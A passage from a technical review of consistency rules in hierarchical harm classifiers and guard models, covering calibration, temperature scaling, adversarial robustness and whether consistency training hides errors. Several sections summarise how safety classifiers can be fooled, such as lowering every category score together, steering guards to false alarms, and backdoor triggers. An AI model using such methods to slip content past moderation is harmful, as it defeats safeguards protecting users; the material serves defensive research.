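Labels limit the damage to calibration but don't remove it. Suppose a classifier can't distinguish two equally common kinds of text, one with self-harm instructions and one harmless. The correct score is then 0.5 for both the parent category, self-harm content, and the child category, self-harm instructions. Training with ordinary cross-entropy produces those scores. If the developer adds semantic loss on the same texts with a weight of 1, the total loss is lowest when the child scores 0.39 and the parent 0.61. With a weight of 0.1, the scores are 0.48 and 0.52. Without labels, the child's score drifts towards 0 and the parent's towards 1. The classifier then reports self-harm content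 without instructions, which is wrong for all of these texts.

The distortion is greatest where the classifier is uncertain. When both scores are 0.5, the gradient of the semantic loss with respect to each head's raw output has a magnitude of 0.17. When both are 0.99, the magnitude is only 0.01 for the parent and 0.0001 for the child. Semantic loss therefore most distorts the scores of texts that an operator would most want to send to a human reviewer.

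Van Krieken and colleagues accept that conditioning the independent outputs on the rule can express the missing uncertainty, but point out that training on the semantic loss doesn't lead the network to outputs that do so. This objection doesn't apply to the layer that renormalises over the permitted worlds, because it uses a different training loss. However, to report about 0.5 for both categories in the example with two kinds of text, that layer needs raw scores such as 0.99 for the child and 0.01 for the parent, which condition to 0.497 and 0.503, so an extreme contradiction between the raw heads can simply mean that the classifier is unsure.

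### Is independence really to blame?

Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, dispute the diagnosis. They represented each light by a handwritten digit, 1 for on and 0 for off, and labelled each pair only by whether it obeyed the rule. Pairs with both lights on were the negative examples. An independent network trained on both kinds of pair learned to read the digits almost perfectly. When the researchers removed the negative examples, the network predicted that both lights were off in every picture, even when both were on. They conclude that the overconfidence comes from leaving out negative examples, which the original form of the semantic loss included.

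This defence helps little with harm categories. No text contains self-harm instructions without being self-harm content, so the rule has no negative examples. Faronius and Dos Martires also say that the 2024 analysis doesn't apply when the semantic loss supplements an ordinary loss on labels, which is how a developer would normally use it. They are right that the network then no longer has to reach complete certainty, but the scores of 0.39 and 0.61 come from that combination of losses, so a milder bias remains on uncertain texts.

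Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) replied in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* that the traffic-light test was too easy, because the network can learn exactly what each digit is from a pair with both lights on and work out the rest from there. They used a harder task, in which the label records only whether two digits, each 0 or 1, are different. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets all the labels right. All 20 of their independent networks learned the labels, but 11 had swapped the digits.

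A well-calibrated network would give each reading a probability of one half. An independent network can't do this and still solve the task. If it gives each digit a 0.5 chance of being 1, it also gives a 0.5 chance that the digits differ, so it can no longer predict the label. The paper proves that independent networks can express this kind of uncertainty only in very limited cases, essentially when the labels fully determine some concepts and carry no information about the others.

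The researchers also tried two types of network that can represent dependence between the digits. A joint network assigns a probability to each of the four digit pairs, and an autoregressive network predicts the first digit, then the second given the first. The researchers trained each type with the semantic loss and with a "spreading" loss, whose target divides the probability equally among all pairs that fit the label. The table shows the calibration error for the digits.

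| Network and loss | Traffic lights | Same or different digits |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, semantic | 0.2% | 55.0% |
| Independent, spreading | 30.2% | 28.7% |
| Joint, semantic | 29.7% | 45.0% |
| Joint, spreading | 0.8% | 6.6% |
| Autoregressive, semantic | 0.1% | 55.0% |
| Autoregressive, spreading | 15.0% | 10.2% |

Dropping independence isn't enough for good calibration. Two of the three networks with errors of 45% or more on the harder task can represent dependence, but they need the spreading loss as well. The joint network with the spreading loss was well calibrated on both tasks, but it classified only 76% of the digits correctly on the traffic-light task, compared with 99.9% for the independent network with semantic loss.

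The spreading loss would also be a poor choice for unlabelled moderation text. "Child implies parent" permits three combinations of labels, so dividing probability equally among them gives every text a score of 0.33 for the child and 0.67 for the parent, however rare the harm is.

*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) takes the middle position that developers can combine logic with neural networks without assuming independence, but that the results about uncertainty apply when they do assume it. Those results usually apply to classifiers that have a separate score for each harm and are trained with semantic loss.

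### Keeping the uncertainty in an ensemble

An ensemble can represent uncertainty that a single independent network can't. Suppose one network gives a text a probability of 1 for both the child and parent categories, and another gives it 0 for both. Each has a semantic loss of zero, and their average is 0.5 for both categories, which is coherent but still uncertain.

*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) turns this idea into a training method. Networks in an ordinary ensemble tend to make the same mistakes, so BEARS adds a loss term that rewards them for interpreting the concepts differently while still predicting the labels. Another term discourages extreme probabilities. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) explains that the networks must agree on any concept that the data and rules determine, so averaging their predictions adds uncertainty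 only where more than one interpretation fits.

The earlier classifier had separate heads for violence and self-harm but learned only whether texts were safe. One network trained this way might give a self-harm text 0.95 for self-harm and 0.05 for violence, and another might reverse these scores. Averaging the two networks gives 0.5 for each category, although both assign a high probability to the text being unsafe. An operator can then block the text but knows to check it before routing it to a crisis line.

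On digit sums like those in MNIST-Half, BEARS predicted the ambiguous digits with more uncertainty than a standard system and several other calibration methods did. However, developers have to train several networks. The method also preserves the disagreement between these networks, which ordinary consistency training is designed to remove.

### How well calibrated are guard models?

Guard models are poorly calibrated to begin with. Even the best of the nine that Liu and colleagues tested had average calibration errors above 10%, and errors varied widely across the 12 benchmarks. WildGuard's error was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another. On responses to jailbreaks, it was 9.2% when Qwen wrote them and 37.3% when Koala did. Several guards made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence.

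Some of these errors would not break any consistency rule. When Liu and colleagues replaced the chatbot's response with a single space, Llama Guard gave it an average 62% probability of being safe after a safe prompt, but only 29% after an unsafe one, so its rating of the response depended partly on the prompt. The rule linking prompt and response sets only a minimum for the response's probability of being unsafe, so a probability that is too high doesn't break it.

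The simplest remedy is temperature scaling, which divides each raw output (the log-odds of "unsafe") by a number T fitted on labelled data. If T is 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81. Scores move towards 0.5 when T is above 1 and away from it when T is below 1. They never cross 0.5, so verdicts at that threshold stay the same.

Liu and colleagues fitted one temperature per guard on a small dataset, XSTest, and used it on every dataset. The average error on responses fell for eight of the nine guards, but by at most 3.3 percentage points, and MD-Judge's rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labelled data. It measures how the guard scores an empty input and corrects for that default preference. This reduced the average error on prompts for five of six guards, mostly by a little, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%.

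Newer studies report larger gains. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models as moderators on about 1,400 items from seven benchmarks. Fitting one temperature per model cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports that one guard's error fell from 4.3% to 1.5%. Hu fitted each temperature on half of the pooled items and tested it on the other half, whereas Liu and colleagues mostly tested on datasets unlike the one they used for fitting. That probably explains much of the difference. Liu and colleagues' tests are closer to the situation of an operator whose traffic changes.

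On benchmarks that didn't overlap with their known training data, the four dedicated guards Hu tested had an average error of 13%, compared with 20.5% for the general-purpose models. However, a model with low error could still moderate poorly. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest error of the five models in Hu's main ranking, 12.7%, but missed 54% of harmful items.

Half the items in Hu's test were harmful, a much larger share than in normal traffic. Suppose a score of 0.8 is correct on that test, and the same classifier is then used where only 1% of texts are harmful. If nothing else about the texts changes, only about 4% of those scored 0.8 will be harmful. Temperature scaling can't correct this, because the scores need to shift towards "safe" and it only moves them towards or away from 0.5.

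Other developers improve calibration by changing what the guard learns. Lek and colleagues trained their guard, which had an error of 8.75%, to reconstruct hidden words of the text, once assuming the text is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. The score depends on which assumption makes the words more probable. Their loss contains no rule about categories, so good calibration doesn't require one.

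### Calibrating heads separately can break the rules

A developer who wants scores to be both calibrated and coherent has to consider the two together. Using the same temperature for every head keeps a child that scored below its parent below it, but using different temperatures can reverse the order. Suppose the child scores 0.80 and the parent 0.85. If calibration leaves the child's score unchanged and applies a temperature of 3 to the parent, the parent's score falls to 0.64, below the child's 0.80.

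Scores for mutually exclusive categories can become incoherent even when the categories share a temperature. Scores of 0.80, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 add up to 0.95, which is within the limit of 1. A temperature of 3 changes them to 0.61, 0.27, 0.27 and 0.27, which add up to 1.43. A developer could repair the scores again after temperature scaling, but the repair can undo some of the calibration, as in the example with two calibrated heads.

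### What consistency training has done so far

There seems to be no published experiment that trains a safety classifier on rules between categories and measures the effect on its calibration. The closest evidence comes from Pinneri and Louizos, who trained six guard models to give paraphrases of a response the same score. They compared three targets for each group of paraphrases: the mean, the median and a "skew-aware" target of their own. If a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest, the skew-aware target is the 25th percentile of the safety scores, so the outliers don't pull it up. If a few look much less safe, it is the 75th percentile, and if the scores are roughly symmetric, it is the 40th.

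The table shows the calibration error on BeaverTails, a set of responses with human safety labels.

| Guard | Before | Mean | Median | Skew-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 28.3% | 26.2% | 28.5% | 18.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 25.6% | 22.9% | 24.9% | 18.3% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 4.7% | 13.7% | 12.0% | 8.9% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 8.7% | 10.1% | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 48.3% | 44.4% | 47.6% | 42.3% |
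| ShieldGemma 9B | 48.3% | 46.4% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| Average | 27.3% | 27.3% | 28.7% | 24.2% |

All three training targets make paraphrases agree, but only the skew-aware target reduced the average calibration error. That target still increased the error of both Granite Guardian models, the two that were already well calibrated. The paper reports reductions of up to 40% in its abstract, but the largest in its tables is 35%.

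The fitted temperatures suggest that the results differ because training made both guards' scores less extreme, which helps an overconfident guard but harms one that isn't. For the smaller Llama Guard, the best temperature fell from 5.0 to 2.8, so it became less overconfident. For the larger Granite Guardian, it fell from 0.96 to 0.57. A temperature below 1 means that the scores are too cautious, so training made a well-calibrated guard underconfident.

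Greater accuracy explains only a small part of the improvement in calibration. The smaller Llama Guard's accuracy rose by 3 percentage points after training, while its calibration error fell by 10.

Temperature scaling helped this guard about as much, reducing its error to 18.1% without changing any verdicts. Using both methods reduced it to 12.0%, and the combination was also best for every other guard except the smaller Granite Guardian. The comparison may understate what temperature scaling can do alone, because the researchers capped the temperature at 5 and four of the six original guards reached that limit. Hu found that one model needed a temperature of 9.

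These results are only weak evidence about how enforcing rules between categories affects calibration. Paraphrases should all have the same score, so training can average out random differences between them. Child and parent scores measure different things, so a gap between them is often correct. The effect on confidence may also be the opposite, since Pinneri and Louizos's training seems to have made scores less extreme, while semantic loss makes uncertain scores more extreme. A hinge penalty doesn't inherently make scores more extreme, but it could still reduce a violation by lowering a correct child score.

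A direct test would be to train the same classifier with and without each loss and compare the calibration of every head. Overall calibration error can be misleading when a harm is rare, because a head that scores every text near zero will have an almost perfect calibration error and Brier score. Researchers would therefore have to measure calibration separately on the texts that receive substantial scores, and count how many harmful texts no longer receive one when the loss is added.

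## Does enforcing consistency make classifiers harder to fool?

If several classifiers have to agree, an attacker may need to fool all of them. *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a cat classifier and an animal classifier. An attacker alters a picture of something else until the cat classifier reports a cat. If the animal classifier still reports no animal, the two outputs conflict, and a system with the rule that cats are animals can lower its confidence in the cat, so the attacker has to fool the animal classifier too.

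How much enforcing consistency protects against attacks depends on what the attacker wants and on whether one change to the input can shift all the heads' outputs together.

### Which attacks break the rule

Most attackers want a harmful text to pass, though some want a harmless one blocked. The table shows how each kind of attack could change the scores for self-harm instructions (the child category) and self-harm (the parent).

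| Text and attack | Child | Parent | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no attack | 0.90 | 0.95 | No |
| Harmful, child lowered | 0.10 | 0.95 | No |
| Harmful, parent lowered | 0.90 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Harmful, both lowered | 0.05 | 0.10 | No |
| Harmless, no attack | 0.05 | 0.10 | No |
| Harmless, child raised | 0.90 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Harmless, parent raised | 0.05 | 0.90 | No |
| Harmless, both raised | 0.85 | 0.90 | No |

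The rule exposes an attacker who lowers only the parent's score or raises only the child's. If an operator blocks only self-harm instructions, an attacker can lower that score alone without violating the rule. An attack that brings every score close to zero doesn't violate it either.

A constraint layer changes how many classifier heads an attacker has to manipulate. C-HMCNN sets the parent's score to the maximum of the raw scores of the parent and its descendants, so hiding a text from the parent means lowering all of those scores, but raising one child's score is enough to cause a false alarm. Other layers compute a child's score by multiplying the parent's score by a conditional score. In that case, lowering the parent's score hides the text from every child, and a false alarm for a child requires both scores to be high.

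### One change can move several heads

Heads on a shared network read the same internal features. For such networks, *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (2020) distinguishes attacks that fool one task from attacks that fool several at once. A simple calculation shows how little the second kind may cost. Suppose each head's raw output is a weighted sum of the shared features, the two sets of weights have the same overall size, and the attacker must lower both outputs by the same amount. Compared with attacking one head, the smallest sufficient change to the features is larger by a factor of

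√(2 / (1 + c))

where c is the cosine similarity of the two sets of weights, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. With c = 0, the attacker needs a change 41% larger. With c = 0.8, which is plausible for a parent and its child, the change is only 5% larger. For n unrelated heads the factor is √n, so even ten of them make the necessary change about three times as large, not ten times.

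Real networks aren't linear, so these figures are only a rough guide. Still, they suggest that consistency training could help the attacker, because two heads can agree on unlabelled text by relying on the same features, which raises c.

### Training with rules and rejecting violations

The most direct experiments on this question used images and are several years old. In *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022) used rules in two ways. During training, they added a constraint loss, a penalty for breaking the rules, which also applied to images without labels. For "child implies parent", the penalty is a × (1 − b), or 0.42 in the running example. After training, their system calculated the same penalty for each new image and rejected the image if the penalty was too high. They set the threshold so that the system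 rejected about 10% of ordinary validation images.

A constraint loss doesn't guarantee coherent scores on new images. If an attack pushes an image away from ordinary ones, the image's scores may conflict, and a system can reject the image on that basis.

The researchers used three datasets. Animals has 33 categories, seven of them species and the rest general features, with rules such as "if it flies and lays eggs, it is a bird". CIFAR-100 has 100 narrow classes and 20 broad ones, linked mainly by parent-child rules. PASCAL-Part links 20 kinds of object to 44 parts, such as wheels and paws. Only 30% of the training images had labels, and in Animals and PASCAL-Part even those images lacked most of their labels.

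The table shows the percentage of correct answers under one standard attack, which ignores the rules. The attacker prepared the images on another network of the same design for the "similar network" columns, and on the target network itself for the "full access" columns.

| Version | Animals, no attack | Animals, similar network | Animals, full access | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, similar network | CIFAR-100, full access |
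|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 98.6 | 47.2 | 21.9 | 59.4 | 49.1 | 26.4 |
| Rules in training | 99.1 | 57.5 | 51.1 | 60.0 | 52.2 | 29.6 |
| Rejection | 92.7 | 66.9 | 36.8 | 57.4 | 57.2 | 37.5 |
| Both | 93.2 | 82.2 | 66.6 | 56.7 | 59.5 | 37.8 |

On Animals, training with the rules and rejection each helped, and combining them helped most. The benefit of training depended on how much of the network it could change. When the researchers trained only the last layer, adding the rules raised accuracy against the similar-network attack from 29.4% to just 29.8%, while rejection alone raised it to 53.7%.

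Part of the gain from rejection comes from the scoring, which counts every rejected attack image as correct and every rejected ordinary image as wrong. On CIFAR-100, a weaker attack prepared on a similar network had almost no effect, and the classifier without rules still scored 59.5%. Rejection raised its score to 66.2% because it removed images that the classifier would have got wrong anyway. The gain was 6.7 points, compared with 8.1 points against the stronger attack in the table.

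CIFAR-100 is also the dataset whose rules most resemble a harm hierarchy. Melacci and colleagues found that attacked CIFAR-100 images often received a wrong narrow class together with its broad class, so the scores were consistent and there was no reason to reject the images. They call such classes strongly paired. Their definition compares rule violations on ordinary data with violations just outside it. If the two are about equal, rejection can't work. Hard constraints pair classes more strongly than a constraint loss does. A constraint layer is the extreme case because its final scores never conflict, so a detector would have to use the raw scores.

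On PASCAL-Part, rejection worked better with classifiers that had not trained on the rules. The same was true on Animals when the rules contained deliberate errors. A rule can therefore be more useful for checking a classifier than for training it, although with correct rules on Animals, doing both worked best.

Attacks can also be detected without rules. The researchers tested a rule-free method that rejects images unlike the training data. Against the similar-network attack on Animals, it reached 79.2% and left accuracy on ordinary images at 98.6%. With the same classifier, rule-based rejection reached 66.9% and 92.7%. On CIFAR-100, the rules did slightly better, at 57.2% compared with 54.2%.

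All the figures in the table come from an attack that ignores the rules. Jia, Qu and Gong (2022) point out in *MultiGuard* that Melacci and colleagues themselves found that an attack can defeat the defence if it takes the rules into account.

One rule required the image classifiers to report at least one class, so an attack that suppressed every class broke it. A moderation system can't use this rule, because most texts belong to no harm category and an empty result isn't suspicious. Without the rule, an attacker can hide a harmful text through shortcut satisfaction, by pushing every score towards zero.

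### Separate classifiers that check the main one

A system can also get its second opinions from classifiers built for the purpose. Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, added auxiliary classifiers for shapes, colours and symbols to a main classifier for road signs. Two kinds of rule connect them:

- A permissive rule runs from the auxiliary feature to the main answer. For example, a sign with the word "STOP" on it is a stop sign.
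- A preventive rule runs from the main answer to a necessary feature. A stop sign must be an octagon, so a sign that isn't an octagon can't be a stop sign.

The rule "self-harm instructions implies self-harm" is permissive if the main question is whether the text is self-harm content, and preventive if the main question is whether it contains self-harm instructions.

The pipeline combines the verdicts in a weighted vote. Its log-odds for "yes" are

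b ± w_main + Σ w_i (permissive features found) − Σ w_j (necessary features missing)

where b is a constant, and the sign before w_main is plus if the main classifier answers "yes" and minus if it answers "no". Suppose b is 0, the main classifier has a weight of 1.5 and the octagon detector a weight of 2. If the main classifier reports a stop sign but the detector finds no octagon, the log-odds are 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. The pipeline gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.38 and overrules the main classifier.

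Gürel and colleagues prove a condition under which the pipeline is more accurate than the main classifier alone, averaged over ordinary and attacked inputs. An auxiliary's truth rate, α, is how often it gives its evidence when it should, and its false rate, ε, is how often it does so when it shouldn't. With n auxiliaries of each kind, all with the same rates, the pipeline is better if

(A − ½ + n(α − ε)) / (n + 1) > √(4 ln(1 / (1 − Ā)) / (n + 1))

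for both ordinary and attacked inputs. Here A is the main classifier's accuracy on that kind of input, and Ā is its average over both.

Suppose ordinary and attacked inputs are equally common, the main classifier is right on 95% of the ordinary ones and 5% of the attacked ones, and every auxiliary has a truth rate of 0.8 and a false rate of 0.2. The condition holds once there are ten auxiliaries of each kind. Fewer may be enough, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

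The proof assumes that the classifiers make their mistakes independently, given the correct answer and whether the input is an attack. Heads that share features are unlikely to meet this assumption. The auxiliary classifiers must also resist the attack themselves. If the attack reverses their rates to 0.2 and 0.8, the left side of the condition becomes negative, and adding more auxiliaries doesn't help.

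The test set had 3,888 images of 12 types of German road sign. In the next table, the attacker changed every pixel by up to a fixed amount.

| Maximum pixel change | Main classifier | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| 4 | 67.3% | 85.4% |
| 8 | 43.1% | 71.8% |
| 16 | 13.5% | 48.9% |
| 32 | 3.6% | 26.1% |

Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked images, matched the pipeline's 71.8% accuracy under attack at a change of 8, but lowered accuracy on ordinary signs to 93.7%. Adding the auxiliaries to that classifier raised accuracy under attack to 81.6% and accuracy on ordinary signs to 96.8%. In a separate test with physical alterations to stop signs, accuracy under attack rose from 5% to 87.5%. All the accuracies in that test are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that it used only about 40 images.

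In these tests the attacker had full access to the main classifier but didn't target the auxiliaries. The results therefore show how much the auxiliaries help when an attack leaves their predictions mostly intact. Gürel and colleagues also report gains against attacks prepared on a copy of the whole pipeline, but such attacks are usually weaker than attacks prepared on the original.

### Guarantees through a reasoning layer

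Yang, Zhao and colleagues wanted a mathematical guarantee in place of a test against particular attacks. Their system has two stages. Separate classifiers score the input, and a Markov logic network, the kind of model that R²-Guard uses, combines their scores according to the rules. The guarantee starts with the classifiers. Each one adds random noise to the input many times and averages the results, a technique called randomised smoothing. If the smoothed score is p and the noise has spread σ, then no change to the input of size C or less can move the score outside the range

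Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − C/σ) to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + C/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A score of 0.95 stays at or above 0.74 if C equals σ, but could fall to 0.36 if C is twice σ.

The second stage calculates how far the final answer can move when each score varies within its range. The exact calculation is in general intractable for large sets of rules, so the researchers compute a safe bound.

The running example shows why the parent's range matters. Suppose an attacker can raise a harmless text's score for self-harm instructions (the child) to 0.90, while the parent's score stays at 0.05. Conditioning on the rule lowers the child's score to 0.31, which avoids a false alarm at a threshold of 0.5. But if the attacker can also raise the parent's score to 0.12, the child's final score is 0.52, so the guarantee fails even though the parent's score is still low.

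Yang and colleagues tested this on photographs of 18 kinds of primate, using 25 separate classifiers for the primates and the groups they belong to. The table shows the percentage of predictions guaranteed to stay correct at σ = 0.25.

| Classifiers attacked | Change of 0.25, with rules | Change of 0.25, single classifier | Change of 0.5, with rules | Change of 0.5, single classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
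| 10% | 85.0 | 53.1 | 76.2 | 20.2 |
| 20% | 76.1 | 53.0 | 59.9 | 20.2 |
| 30% | 72.2 | 52.9 | 53.2 | 20.1 |
| 50% | 60.3 | 52.4 | 34.2 | 20.0 |

The advantage shrinks as the attack affects more classifiers. In moderation, every classifier receives the same text, so rewriting that text can affect all of them. This table doesn't include that case. The hierarchy also can't distinguish between classes that share a parent. If an attack completely fools the gorilla classifier, the rules can't determine whether the animal is a gorilla, an orangutan or a chimpanzee, because all three are great apes.

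A second experiment did attack every classifier. Three language models extracted share prices and price changes from news articles, and the rules required the figures to agree arithmetically. When the attack lowered each model's confidence in its top answer by 0.5, the guaranteed share was 100% with the rules and 94.7% without them. When it lowered confidence by 0.9, the shares were 58.8% and 38.4%. But the researchers changed the confidence scores directly rather than the text, so they didn't have to find wording that would lower the scores. Arithmetic is also a much tighter constraint than a hierarchy, because two correct figures determine the third.

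A classifier can have guarantees for several labels at once without using logical rules. MultiGuard smooths a single classifier and guarantees that it will still report at least a certain number of an image's true labels when the image is changed. On a standard set of photographs, with three labels reported and changes of size up to 0.5, it guaranteed an average recall of 66.4%, compared with 51.6% for an earlier method.

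All these guarantees apply only to small numerical changes. Rewording a request or translating it into another language is not a small change in this sense, so the percentages don't apply to jailbreaks.

### Robust training at each level of a hierarchy

In *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021) focused on serious mistakes, in which an attack moves an image into the wrong broad class. One network chooses the broad class, and separate networks choose the narrow class within each broad one. The final score is the product of the two probabilities, so the levels can't conflict, and the method doesn't look for contradictions. The researchers trained every network on attacked images and report significantly better resistance to serious mistakes than with one ordinary network trained the same way.

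The improvement shows that a hierarchy can help by dividing up the training, even when there is no inconsistency for the system to detect. For moderation, this suggests making the parent's head robust on its own, especially in a design that multiplies scores.

### Attacks on language-model guards

Newer tests on safety classifiers support the case against consistency more than the case for it. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, attacked four guard models that check images together with text. They altered harmless images in ways too subtle for people to see, and the guards then blocked 78–84% of ordinary requests containing those images, whatever the user had written. The attacker needed full access to the guard, which is realistic for models with public weights.

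A guard of this kind outputs "unsafe" together with a category of harm, and the attack can steer which category. The attack shifts the guard's internal representation of the image towards that of unsafe images. Both parts of the output depend on these shared features, so they change together. The false verdict therefore satisfies the rule that a harmful category implies "unsafe", and a consistency check does not detect the error.

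Text guards are also vulnerable to attacks that cause false alarms. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an attack that makes safeguards block most of a service's safe requests. *DACE* (2026) tries to remove this weakness by training on harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. With a maximum layer, a developer would need such examples for every child category, because a false alarm in any one child also flags the parent.

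Consistency rules could, in principle, catch attacks that fool one classifier but not a related one. *Poly-Guard* (2025) attacked five guard models using harmful examples that all five had caught before the attack. The most robust, WildGuard, still missed 19.8% on average afterwards, and the models resisted attacks better in high-severity categories. If an attack hides "harassment" but not the more severe "threatening harassment", the two outputs contradict each other, since threatening harassment is a type of harassment. Raising the harassment score to resolve the contradiction would undo the attack. *Poly-Guard* didn't test for such contradictions, and the benefit would disappear if training made both classifiers equally easy to fool.

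Tests of systems that do use rules or consistency have not yet shown whether these methods make classifiers harder to fool. *ConceptGuard* (2025) applies a voting rule to detectors of jailbreak concepts inside a language model. It caught 78.8% of harmful prompts, compared with 39.2% for a small version of Llama Guard, but it also blocked 21.6% of safe prompts, while Llama Guard blocked none. A lower threshold might have had a similar effect. *ConsisGuard* (2026) reports strong results on prompt and response benchmarks, but it trains for agreement between a guard's written reasoning and its verdict, which is a different kind of consistency. R²-Guard's jailbreak results are also inconclusive because the test contained no harmless prompts.

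*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) studied a different threat, in which an attacker plants examples in the training data so that a trigger later causes a mistake. The protection from adding logical reasoning to a network depended strongly on the logic of the task. The network still learned the trigger, and any protection came from the rules limiting the trigger's effect. This agrees with Melacci and colleagues' image results, where more detailed rules exposed attacks better than CIFAR-100's plain hierarchy did.

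### The limits of fixed attack tests

Developers often test a defence on a fixed collection of attacks, many of them designed for other systems, but a real attacker can adapt. Jia and colleagues note that more advanced attacks often break defences that come without a guarantee. Fixed tests may overstate robustness especially for consistency training. A fixed attack aimed at one head tends not to affect the others and so causes contradictions, which an attacker who checks all the heads can avoid.

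Measured robustness also depends on the attacker's goal. Ma and colleagues tested a standard network on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary attack, which accepts any wrong answer. The attack caused many more errors, but 80% of the network's errors under attack stayed within the correct broad class, compared with 84% on unaltered images. A test based on this attack would make the broad classes look safer than they are, so Ma and colleagues wrote an attack that tries every narrow class outside the correct broad one. A fair test of a harm hierarchy would likewise need separate attacks for hiding a child category, hiding its parent category and raising false alarms.

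Purpose-built classifiers need the same scrutiny. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) compared them with general language models acting as judges and found that designing a classifier for safety didn't ensure robustness, which depended on the task.

A fixed test also leaves out how much effort an attack takes. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures how much computation an attacker needs to succeed. It studied text-generating models, not classifiers, and compared a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training against the original. The extra training increased the computation needed for attacks involving harassment and misinformation. But for cybercrime and for chemical and biological weapons or drugs, attackers got more harmful output per unit of computation from the safety-trained version. An average over all categories can hide such reversals, and an attacker can choose the weakest category.

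## Does consistency training correct errors or hide them?

If the true labels follow a rule, at least one head is wrong whenever the heads' verdicts break it, so an operator can find some of a classifier's errors without labelling any texts. Consistency training removes these contradictions, but it can do so either by correcting the wrong verdict or by changing the right one to match it.

### What a violation proves

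The violation rate sets a minimum for the heads' combined error rate. If two heads' verdicts break a rule on 6% of texts, their error rates add up to at least 6%, and the worse head is wrong on at least 3% of texts. With several rules, the minimum number of errors on a text is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all the rules to hold. If three child heads flag a text and their parent head doesn't, the minimum is one error, because changing the parent's verdict would satisfy every rule. But if the parent is right, all three flags are false alarms.

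*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios et al., 2017) uses this fact to estimate how often each classifier is wrong. The method assumes that classifiers are more likely to be right when they agree, and that at least one is wrong when their verdicts break a rule. It then searches for the true labels and error rates that best fit all the verdicts. Agreement alone can't distinguish classifiers that are usually right from classifiers that are usually wrong, because the verdicts fit equally well if every true label is reversed and each classifier's error rate is swapped with its accuracy. A parent-child rule can help because it may no longer hold when the labels are reversed. For example, "every cat is an animal" would become "everything that isn't a cat isn't an animal", which is false.

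The researchers tested the method on about 554,000 noun phrases, with six classifiers and 11 linked categories, such as "animal" and "bird". Its estimates of the six classifiers' error rates were off by a total of 0.18, or about 3 percentage points per classifier, compared with a total of 0.29 for the best earlier method. Training the classifiers to agree would undermine this kind of estimate, because their agreement would no longer be independent evidence that they are right.

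The argument also depends on the rule being true. If the rule is doubtful, such as "self-harm intent implies self-harm", both heads may be right even when they conflict, and reviewing these conflicts can reveal that the rule needs an exception.

### Errors that agree

Most kinds of error don't violate the consistency rule. A parent and a child can have three pairs of true labels, and their two heads can output four pairs of verdicts. Of the 12 combinations of labels and verdicts, three are entirely right and nine contain an error. Only three of those nine violate the rule. The other six are consistent, including the case in which both heads miss a set of instructions.

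Classifiers can share errors even if nobody trained them to agree. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 language models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, though some agreement is inevitable when there are only a few wrong options. The results also show that a consensus can add little. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

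Making errors overlap also reduces violations without correcting anything. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the standard formula for the share of inputs that two safeguards both miss:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two heads' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. Suppose the child and parent heads each miss 10% of texts that contain self-harm instructions. A text breaks the rule if the parent head misses it and the child head catches it.

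| Correlation between misses | Both heads miss | Violation | At least one head catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 4.5% | 94.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 90% |

If training raises the correlation between the two heads' misses from 0 to 0.5, consistency violations fall by half, but the share of texts that both heads miss rises from 1% to 5.5%. Each head still catches 90% of the texts, so measuring the heads separately wouldn't reveal the change. Training could have this effect if it leads both heads to rely on the same features of the text.

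### Sixty violations

The violation rate can't distinguish corrected errors from hidden ones. Suppose, for example, that the child head flags 60 texts that the parent head doesn't. In 45 of them, the parent head missed the harm. The other 15 are harmless, and the child head flagged them by mistake.

A developer could remove all 60 violations by raising the parent's score or lowering the child's. The table also shows the ideal result, in which training corrects whichever head was wrong.

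| Change | Harms caught by parent | False alarms by parent | Harms caught by child | False alarms by child | Wrong verdicts | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 45 | 15 | 60 | 60 |
| Raise the parent | 45 | 15 | 45 | 15 | 30 | 0 |
| Suppress the child | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Correct each error | 45 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

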